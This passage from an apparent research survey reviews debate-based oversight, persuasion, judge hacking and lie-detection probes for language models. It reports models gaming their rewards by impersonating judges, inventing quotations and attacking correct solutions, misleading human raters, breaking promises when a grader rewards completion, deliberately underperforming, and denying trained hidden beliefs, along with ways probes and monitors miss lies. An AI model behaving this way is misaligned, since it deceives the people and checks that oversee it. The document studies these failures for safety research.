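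The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judges in those pairings also checked solutions much less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Because both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

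These results count against the forecast that falsehoods will start to win once the capability gap between debaters and judge is large enough. A general capability gap may be the wrong measure, because a critic that is better at spotting errors can help the judge even as the gap widens. However, the wrong solutions in this experiment were honest mistakes and the critic never had to defend a falsehood, so the results are better evidence about catching errors than about resisting deliberate deception.

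Elasky and colleagues also found that removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Khan's AI judges did not become more accurate with extra rounds either. These results give little support to the idea that a long debate gradually exposes a liar, as in Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes. In that example, though, the debate narrows to one claim that the judge can check, whereas the debaters in these experiments argued freely and the judge weighed everything they wrote. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this free-form format directly.

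### Persuasion without an opponent

There is much more evidence on how people respond to models that argue alone than to models that debate. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024) compared three generations of Claude by how far their arguments shifted people's views. Each generation was more persuasive than the last, among both the small models and the most capable ones. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model, was about as persuasive as human writers.

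Durmus and colleagues also tried replacing the human readers with AI models, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's, as the LessWrong post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* points out. This is another reason for caution about debate trends measured with AI judges.

Size alone seems to add little to a model's persuasiveness. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) tested messages from models of different sizes on 25,982 Americans. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added only a fixed amount. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

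*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But it had only twelve results to compare, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Increasing a model's size or tailoring its arguments to the individual had smaller effects. New training, which usually comes with a new generation of models, may explain why each generation of Claude was more persuasive even though size adds little.

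Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These methods worked by getting models to use more information, so the errors may have been a side effect of making more claims rather than what persuaded people.

These trials show that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. Forecasts based only on model size would miss much of this change. The trials can't show whether false positions gained more than true ones, because political opinions have no agreed correct answers.

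### Why an opponent makes a difference

When a model argues alone for a false answer, its success depends on its skill at defending that answer and on the judge's resistance. If the model's skill rises and the judge's resistance stays the same, the judge accepts false answers more often. In a debate between two copies of the model, the false answer's success depends on the difference between the model's skill at defending it and its skill at defending the true answer. Both skills usually improve in stronger models, so false answers win more often only if the skill at defending them improves faster.

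Michael and colleagues expected that greater ability would help honest debaters and dishonest consultants, and the mistakes people made in Khan's experiment suggest the same. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

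Stronger debaters can also make falsehoods harder to expose. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task.

The opponent is useful only if its better arguments reach the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. In Elasky's study, the judges that merely summarised the critic had the evidence but didn't use it. Engels and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. In each case, the honest side could become much more capable without making the judge any harder to mislead.

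### What a direct test would need

None of these studies kept both the human judges and the questions the same while testing several generations of debaters. Each lacks at least one part of such an experiment:

| Study | What made models stronger | Who judged | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, main tournament | Better models, selected or revised arguments | AI models | Human judges |
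| Khan and colleagues, weaker debaters | Better models, selected arguments | People | The same questions for every debater |
| Kenton and colleagues | Better models, selected arguments | AI models | Human judges and rebuttals |
| Engels and colleagues | General ability | AI models | Human judges and a separate rating for the false side |
| Elasky and colleagues | Different pairs of models | AI models | Human judges and a debater that must defend a falsehood |
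| Anthropic | New generations | People | An opponent and an answer key |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Training, prompting and size | People | An opponent and an answer key |

A direct test could use three generations of models. Each would argue the false side against every generation on the true side, which makes nine combinations. Experimenters would use the same questions in all nine, assign judges to combinations at random, and never show a judge the same question twice.

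Pairing old models with new ones would separate gains in deceiving from gains in exposing deception. Experimenters could also run consultancies on the same questions to measure how often each generation's false arguments persuade judges without an opponent.

Detecting a rise in the false side's win rate from 12% to 20% would take about 330 independent judgments per combination, or nearly 3,000 for all nine. It would take more if judgments share judges or questions. That many is realistic, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments.

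Their judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Experimenters could therefore show judges finished transcripts, which is cheaper than running live debates. Experimenters would still need working copies of older models to argue against new ones, so at least some of the models should have downloadable weights. They should also record how often each model concedes or refuses.

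The questions need to include some that are hard to reason through. Khan's judges lacked only the story, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning. An experiment limited to such questions could find that the truth advantage grows with each generation, but it would reveal little about what happens when judges can see all the evidence but can't follow the argument.

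## Whether training against a judge teaches deception

A model rewarded for a judge's approval may learn to be right more often, or only to seem right. To find out which, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, on questions with known answers. If approval rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge's errors, a behavior called judge hacking.

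### How approval and correctness come apart

Suppose a model answers a share *q* of its questions correctly. If *H* and *F* are again the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the overall approval rate is

*A* = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Training on the judge's verdicts rewards any change that raises *A*. The model can raise *A* without deception by getting more answers right or explaining its right answers more clearly, or it can deceive the judge by making its wrong answers more convincing.

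The gap between approval and correctness is

*A* − *q* = (1 − *q*)*F* − *q*(1 − *H*)

or the wrong answers that the judge accepts minus the right answers that the judge rejects. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Approval is 66%, six points above correctness. If training leaves correctness at 60% but raises the two acceptance rates to 95% and 60%, approval reaches 81% and the gap grows to 21 points. Wrong answers account for 12 of the 15 extra points, and clearer right answers for the other three. A widening gap is therefore a reasonable proxy for learned deception, but *F* is a better one wherever experimenters can measure it.

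### People judging before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured these rates with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. For the stories, they hired 35 people, who had three minutes to review the story and the model's argument. For the programs, they recruited ten students, who had ten minutes to review each program and could run it.

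Asking people to score every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues trained against substitutes for human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one that imitated human judgments from Khan and colleagues' experiments and one that imitated votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, because a pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few easy tests.

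| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier human judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

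Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which questions it missed. People hadn't become careless either, since they used their full three minutes on the stories whether or not the model had been trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

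After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

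Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key instead of on approval. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not training in general.

However, the experiment had serious bugs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found, among other problems, that the software had cut off part of the model's input during training. They argue that a model that can't learn to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive. They reran the story experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. With a newer model and more realistic settings, the judge hacking disappeared, but the model still learned little useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved correctness, the reverse of the original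 result.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the software had cut off about 35% of the prompts, so that result is also in doubt. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

Wen's human judges approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and the bugs don't change that. But because of the bugs, the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches a model to mislead people when it could have learned the right answers. It is better evidence about what happens when a model is rewarded for approval on questions it cannot answer, which could also happen without any bug if the questions were hard enough.

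### Early attempts to train debaters

If training against a judge teaches deception, an opponent who exposes false claims might prevent it. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue for either answer to a QuALITY question before an AI judge. Neither debater saw the other's argument. Later checkpoints beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters did not make the judge clearly more or less accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Radhakrishnan trained it on the answer key alongside the debaters.

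In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model, once as a debater and once as a consultant, while keeping the judge fixed. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained to imitate human verdicts. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, so the false side won less often. Training the consultant did not change the judge's accuracy.

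Deception by the consultant rose with training, even though accuracy stayed flat. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. Accuracy averaged about 68% across the checkpoints. If it was 68% both before and after training, *F* rose from about 18% to 32%, and *H* rose from about 54% to 68%. The two increases cancelled out in the accuracy figure, as in the earlier comparison of two consultants.

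The two models also learned to use quotes differently. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training. The consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. A debater that only repeats a claim risks losing to an opponent with better evidence.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

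The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most detailed of these studies. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

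In the baseline, the model acted only as a generator. It wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts on each solution and set the generator's reward to the fraction that were favourable, so six approvals out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. Training in both roles updated the same underlying model. Neither the judge nor the training rewards used the answer key.

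To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The MCC uses four counts: correct solutions the judge accepts (*TP*) or rejects (*FN*), and wrong solutions the judge accepts (*FP*) or rejects (*TN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. These invented figures for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, show how the score responds to two kinds of hacking:

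| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Approval | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| The generator hacks the judge | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 93% | 0.33 |
| The critic hacks the judge | 35 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 38% | 0.38 |

The MCC falls in both cases, even though the false-acceptance rate rises in one and drops to 10% in the other. A falling MCC therefore shows that someone is misleading the judge, but not who. When the solution is correct, the critic is the one arguing for a false claim.

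In the baseline, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The generator's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

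With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only two points and is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline before it got worse. But some of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Accuracy levelled off by about 40% of the way through, and neither role seemed to improve much after that, but accuracy could still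 have declined in a longer run.

In preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline unless the critic kept learning alongside the generator. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made hacking faster.

Training did not always reward lying. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. At that stage, correct answers were apparently the easier way to win. The baseline generator began to hack the judge only after it had learned to ignore the instruction.

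Judge hacking may generalize easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, but skill at convincing the judge carried over better. They suggest the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could lead a model to mislead it on many others.

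### When the critic misleads the judge

The critics in these stable runs had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

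The limits reduced the critic's deception but did not end it. Critics tried bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues had initially told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding brought no reward. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but those replies also became more aggressive.

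Kenton and colleagues can accept a lying critic because developers would discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning makes sense for supervision but is less reassuring for predicting deception, because the critic and the generator are the same model. The training that makes its solutions more accurate also rewards it for convincing a judge that correct solutions are wrong, and nobody tested whether that skill carries over to other tasks.

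Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. They used easier mathematics problems, with a Qwen model as both proposer (their equivalent of the generator) and critic, and a weaker Llama model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the proposer in the first and attacked in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

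Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. Wells and colleagues had also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. On harder problems, a model can still earn reward by learning mathematics and finding real errors.

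Wells and colleagues had a different explanation, which was that their critic always earned more when the judge rejected a solution, correct or not, and always had the last word. Both conditions also held in Kenton's main debate runs, yet the judge there stayed reliable. Problem difficulty may explain this, but so may the word limit, because Kenton's critics dominated the judge even on the harder problems when they had no limit. Neither team varied difficulty and word limit separately. A run on Wells's easier problems with critiques limited to 100 words would help show which matters more.

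### Learning what the judge wants

A model could win approval through habits that happened to work, without representing the judge, or it could learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that. The second possibility is more worrying because such a model could adapt its deception to a new judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of reward-seeking in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

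They gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training, by training the copies further on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task it could not complete without that tool.

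An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was not simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

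The later checkpoints also chose the grader's preference more often on harmless points of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend varied between tasks. Most of the tasks involved coding, and the documents may have affected the two checkpoints differently in ways unrelated to the grader. Still, the result makes a debate experiment harder to interpret. A model like the late checkpoint might argue honestly when it predicts that the judge will catch lies and dishonestly when it predicts that the judge will miss them, so its honesty with one judge would not reliably predict its honesty with another.

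Competition can also push models toward deception without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had AI agents bid for contracts by telling a client, played by GPT-4o, what they could offer. The client could not see the agents' true abilities. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Nobody told the agents to lie or said they could. After one revision, GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and deceived in more of their turns.

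It isn't clear that the extra deception won the contracts. At least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood before the agents revised anything, so the agents turned towards deception less than the title suggests. When the researchers steered the revisions towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, with deception in only about 40% of its turns. But an AI auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from that version than from the unguided one, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The agents may have won more mainly because they had learned to write better bids.

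### Mistakes, lies and human judges

A wrong answer that becomes more convincing during training may still be an honest mistake. Wen's models could have learned to write confident, orderly arguments for whatever answer they had reached. Judges would then approve more of their wrong answers, even if the models never recognised those answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity and did little better than chance, which leaves the question open.

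Kenton's critic offers a stronger hint that a model knew which solutions were correct. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train it to say whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. The model therefore had the ability to recognise many of the correct solutions that critics in the main runs attacked. But those critics had never received that training, so they may not have used the ability. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, which suggests that convincing this judge was harder than telling whether a solution was correct.

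The curves also don't show whether people would make the same mistakes as the AI judges. Some hacks look unlikely to work on people, who would probably notice a mathematics solution that impersonates the judge and might find a critic's capital letters off-putting. Arnesen and colleagues found that even another AI model responded differently to a consultant's tricks. When they showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained on human verdicts, the win rates it gave different checkpoints of the debater closely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but for the consultant the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

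Other hacks do transfer to human judges. Wen's programming model was trained only on the results of two simple tests, with no human verdicts, yet its faulty programs fooled people more often afterwards. The test results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63). The more closely a training judge resembles people, the more likely a model that learns to fool the judge will also fool people.

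Experimenters could measure this directly by showing people solutions from several checkpoints of a run like Kenton's baseline, without saying which checkpoint wrote them. The problems would need to be ones that every checkpoint got wrong, as Wen and colleagues' were. If both people and the AI judge approved wrong solutions more often as training went on, the model would have learned to mislead people without training on their verdicts.

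## Evidence that the debater knew its claim was false

If deception is defined in terms of belief, a debater that wins with the wrong answer has deceived the judge only if it believed that answer was wrong. Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from its answers to neutral questions, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its internal activity.

### Asking the question outside the debate

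The simplest check is to ask the model the question in a new conversation, where it has no side to defend. One answer may be a guess, so experimenters ask repeatedly. A model guessing at random between two options will give the same answer three times in a row in 1 case out of 4, five times in 1 out of 16, and ten times in 1 out of 512. But a model that doesn't know the answer may always pick the first option, which would look consistent until someone swapped the order or reworded the question.

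Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of honesty on this kind of check. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to write publicity for someone who would benefit. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no claims. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief. Otherwise, the benchmark makes two comparisons:

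- The model lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.
- The model was inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth.

A model can therefore be honest and wrong, or accurate and dishonest. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which counts a model as lying only if it has a consistent belief. Larger models more often gave consistent answers when asked neutrally.

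As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the MASK benchmark's labels in 84% of cases. MASK detects only false statements, so it would miss a debater that misleads with true quotations.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one group of MASK prompts has no belief questions because the prompts already supply the relevant facts. A debater given a 5,000-token story similarly has the facts, but it can misread the story, so experimenters should still ask it belief questions.

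A faulty answer key can also make honest answers look like lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a dataset in which a model counted as lying if it answered a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the user seemed dangerous. An AI checker disputed the answer key in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest cases.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

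A neutral question reveals what a model believes when it isn't asked to argue. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough to judge whether the model is being deceptive under pressure. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, so they cannot test whether a deception detector works. They describe three obstacles.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex, so it does not by itself show that the debater knew its claim was false. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have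 planned to get around the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The same doubt applies to a debater whose training has made all its arguments sound confident.

The second obstacle is role-play. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it seemed to be writing fiction, since its reply opened with "I snap to attention" and described its own steady voice. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. Most found them much less plausible than prompts from actual users, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

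Instructions can cause similar confusion. A user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It knew the answer was false but was hardly trying to deceive anyone.

The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They concluded that Gemini had probably believed it was Qwen, but was only playing a role after the MASK prompt. A debater could also come to believe its assigned answer while arguing for it, and a neutral question asked beforehand wouldn't reveal the change.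 Asking again during the debate may not help either, because a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie in its answer to that question.

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these obstacles:

| Workaround | What it offers | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes are false, and ignore intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish the belief |
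| Label cases by the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model never writes down gets labelled honest |
| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers choose what it believes | The training may not take, and checking it raises the same problems |
| Study deception in ordinary use | Actions can reveal a belief that words hide | There are more innocent explanations to rule out |
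| Hope that detectors built on simple cases work on harder ones | This has often worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of the harder cases |

They consider all five useful but none sufficient. Other researchers share the concern about labels. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a workshop of about 25 researchers that the research organisation FAR.AI held in February 2026. Participants agreed almost unanimously that researchers working on detecting deception must explain how they know whether a model is lying.

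Debate experiments avoid some of this difficulty. Smith and colleagues point out that people infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, whereas a language model's goals are usually as uncertain as its beliefs. In a debate, the experimenters set the goal. If a model told to win picks out the one passage that supports the false answer and avoids the passage that refutes it, that choice suggests it understood the story. The role-play objection still applies in full, since an assigned debater is playing a part.

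### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a private scratchpad. If a debater writes there that the answer it has to defend is wrong, experimenters have good evidence that it knew its claim was false.

An empty scratchpad is much weaker evidence of honesty. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read transcripts and decide whether each model was lying. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers it identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.98 with Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, but only 0.53 with Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before it answers. Models could also learn to keep their plans out of their reasoning, particularly if developers penalise incriminating thoughts during training.

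Asking a model to confess can mislead, because some models admit to hidden behaviours that nobody trained into them. When Cooney and colleagues asked the standard Llama 3.3 70B about four such behaviours, including inventing citations, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models confessed at most 2.5% of the time.

### Classifiers trained on internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to use these numbers to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. In principle, it could detect a lie that can't be detected from the model's words alone.

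To test probes, researchers need models known to believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained seven hidden behaviours separately into each of two Qwen models and dropped one version that did not lie consistently, which left 13.

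One of these models believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine form, *allée*, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then denies it. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, and the gender models acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6.

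The table compares detectors on these models and on models that were simply prompted to lie about trivia. It gives median balanced accuracy and, in the last two columns, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
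|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, these detectors and the AI judge that read the reasoning all worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On trained lies, only the AI judge did well, at 0.82. That score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the test cases include only lies that some method can detect. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about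 what a model believes.

Still, both probes ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, so part of their failure came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probes flagged 1% of ordinary assistant replies. Experimenters running debates could instead set it using speeches whose honesty they have already checked.

Later probes did much better on some of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on seven of the Institute's models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately fails at mathematics. But this study also kept only lies that the written reasoning confirmed. Measuring how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when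 asked if it had been truthful worked about as well as the best probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both.

The probe may have failed on the mathematics model because the model didn't believe it had anything to hide. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the model's deliberate mistakes into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They had also trained their own model to promote a fictional company to business customers only, and to deny doing so. The probe caught its denials to business customers almost perfectly but rarely flagged the same denials to free users, perhaps because the model didn't believe it had that goal in those conversations. Experimenters should therefore check a debater's belief in a setting as close to the debate as possible.

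### Probes and assigned sides

Debate is a difficult setting for lie-detection probes because the debater has instructions to defend its side. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on falsehoods from three models that answered factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

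Von Klinski and colleagues then checked whether the probes were responding to something other than truth. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one, 11, in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. A second test made the false answer more likely in context, and a third made it the character's private belief. Every existing probe failed at least one test, but a new probe that they trained on better-balanced examples passed all three.

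A debater on the false side follows its instructions when it says something false, and in a debate that falsehood is also a likely thing for it to say. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience or unlikely statements instead of deception would therefore rate the debater as honest. Experimenters can guard against this by including true-side speeches given under the same instructions. They can also stop the debate, tell the model it no longer has a side, ask it which option is right, and apply the probe to its answer.

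Probes also miss models that have convinced themselves that their claims are true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes caught a knowingly deceptive model in 96% of cases, but caught a model that generated justifications for its hostile behaviour in 33%. If a debater had truly convinced itself, missing it would be correct here, because it would be mistaken rather than lying. But a low probe score could come from either a sincere debater or a liar the probe doesn't detect.

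### Lie detectors during training

A developer could also use a probe to stop training from rewarding lies, as Cundy and Gleave proposed in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). The probe checks each response before anyone rates it. Suspicious responses go to an expensive, reliable rater, and the rest go to a cheap rater who is easily fooled. The trained model lied more when the probe caught fewer lies.

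Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated this with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They simulated a cheap rater who preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. This measure leaves out the lies the detector catches, so larger models may have lied less, or their lies may have been easier to detect.

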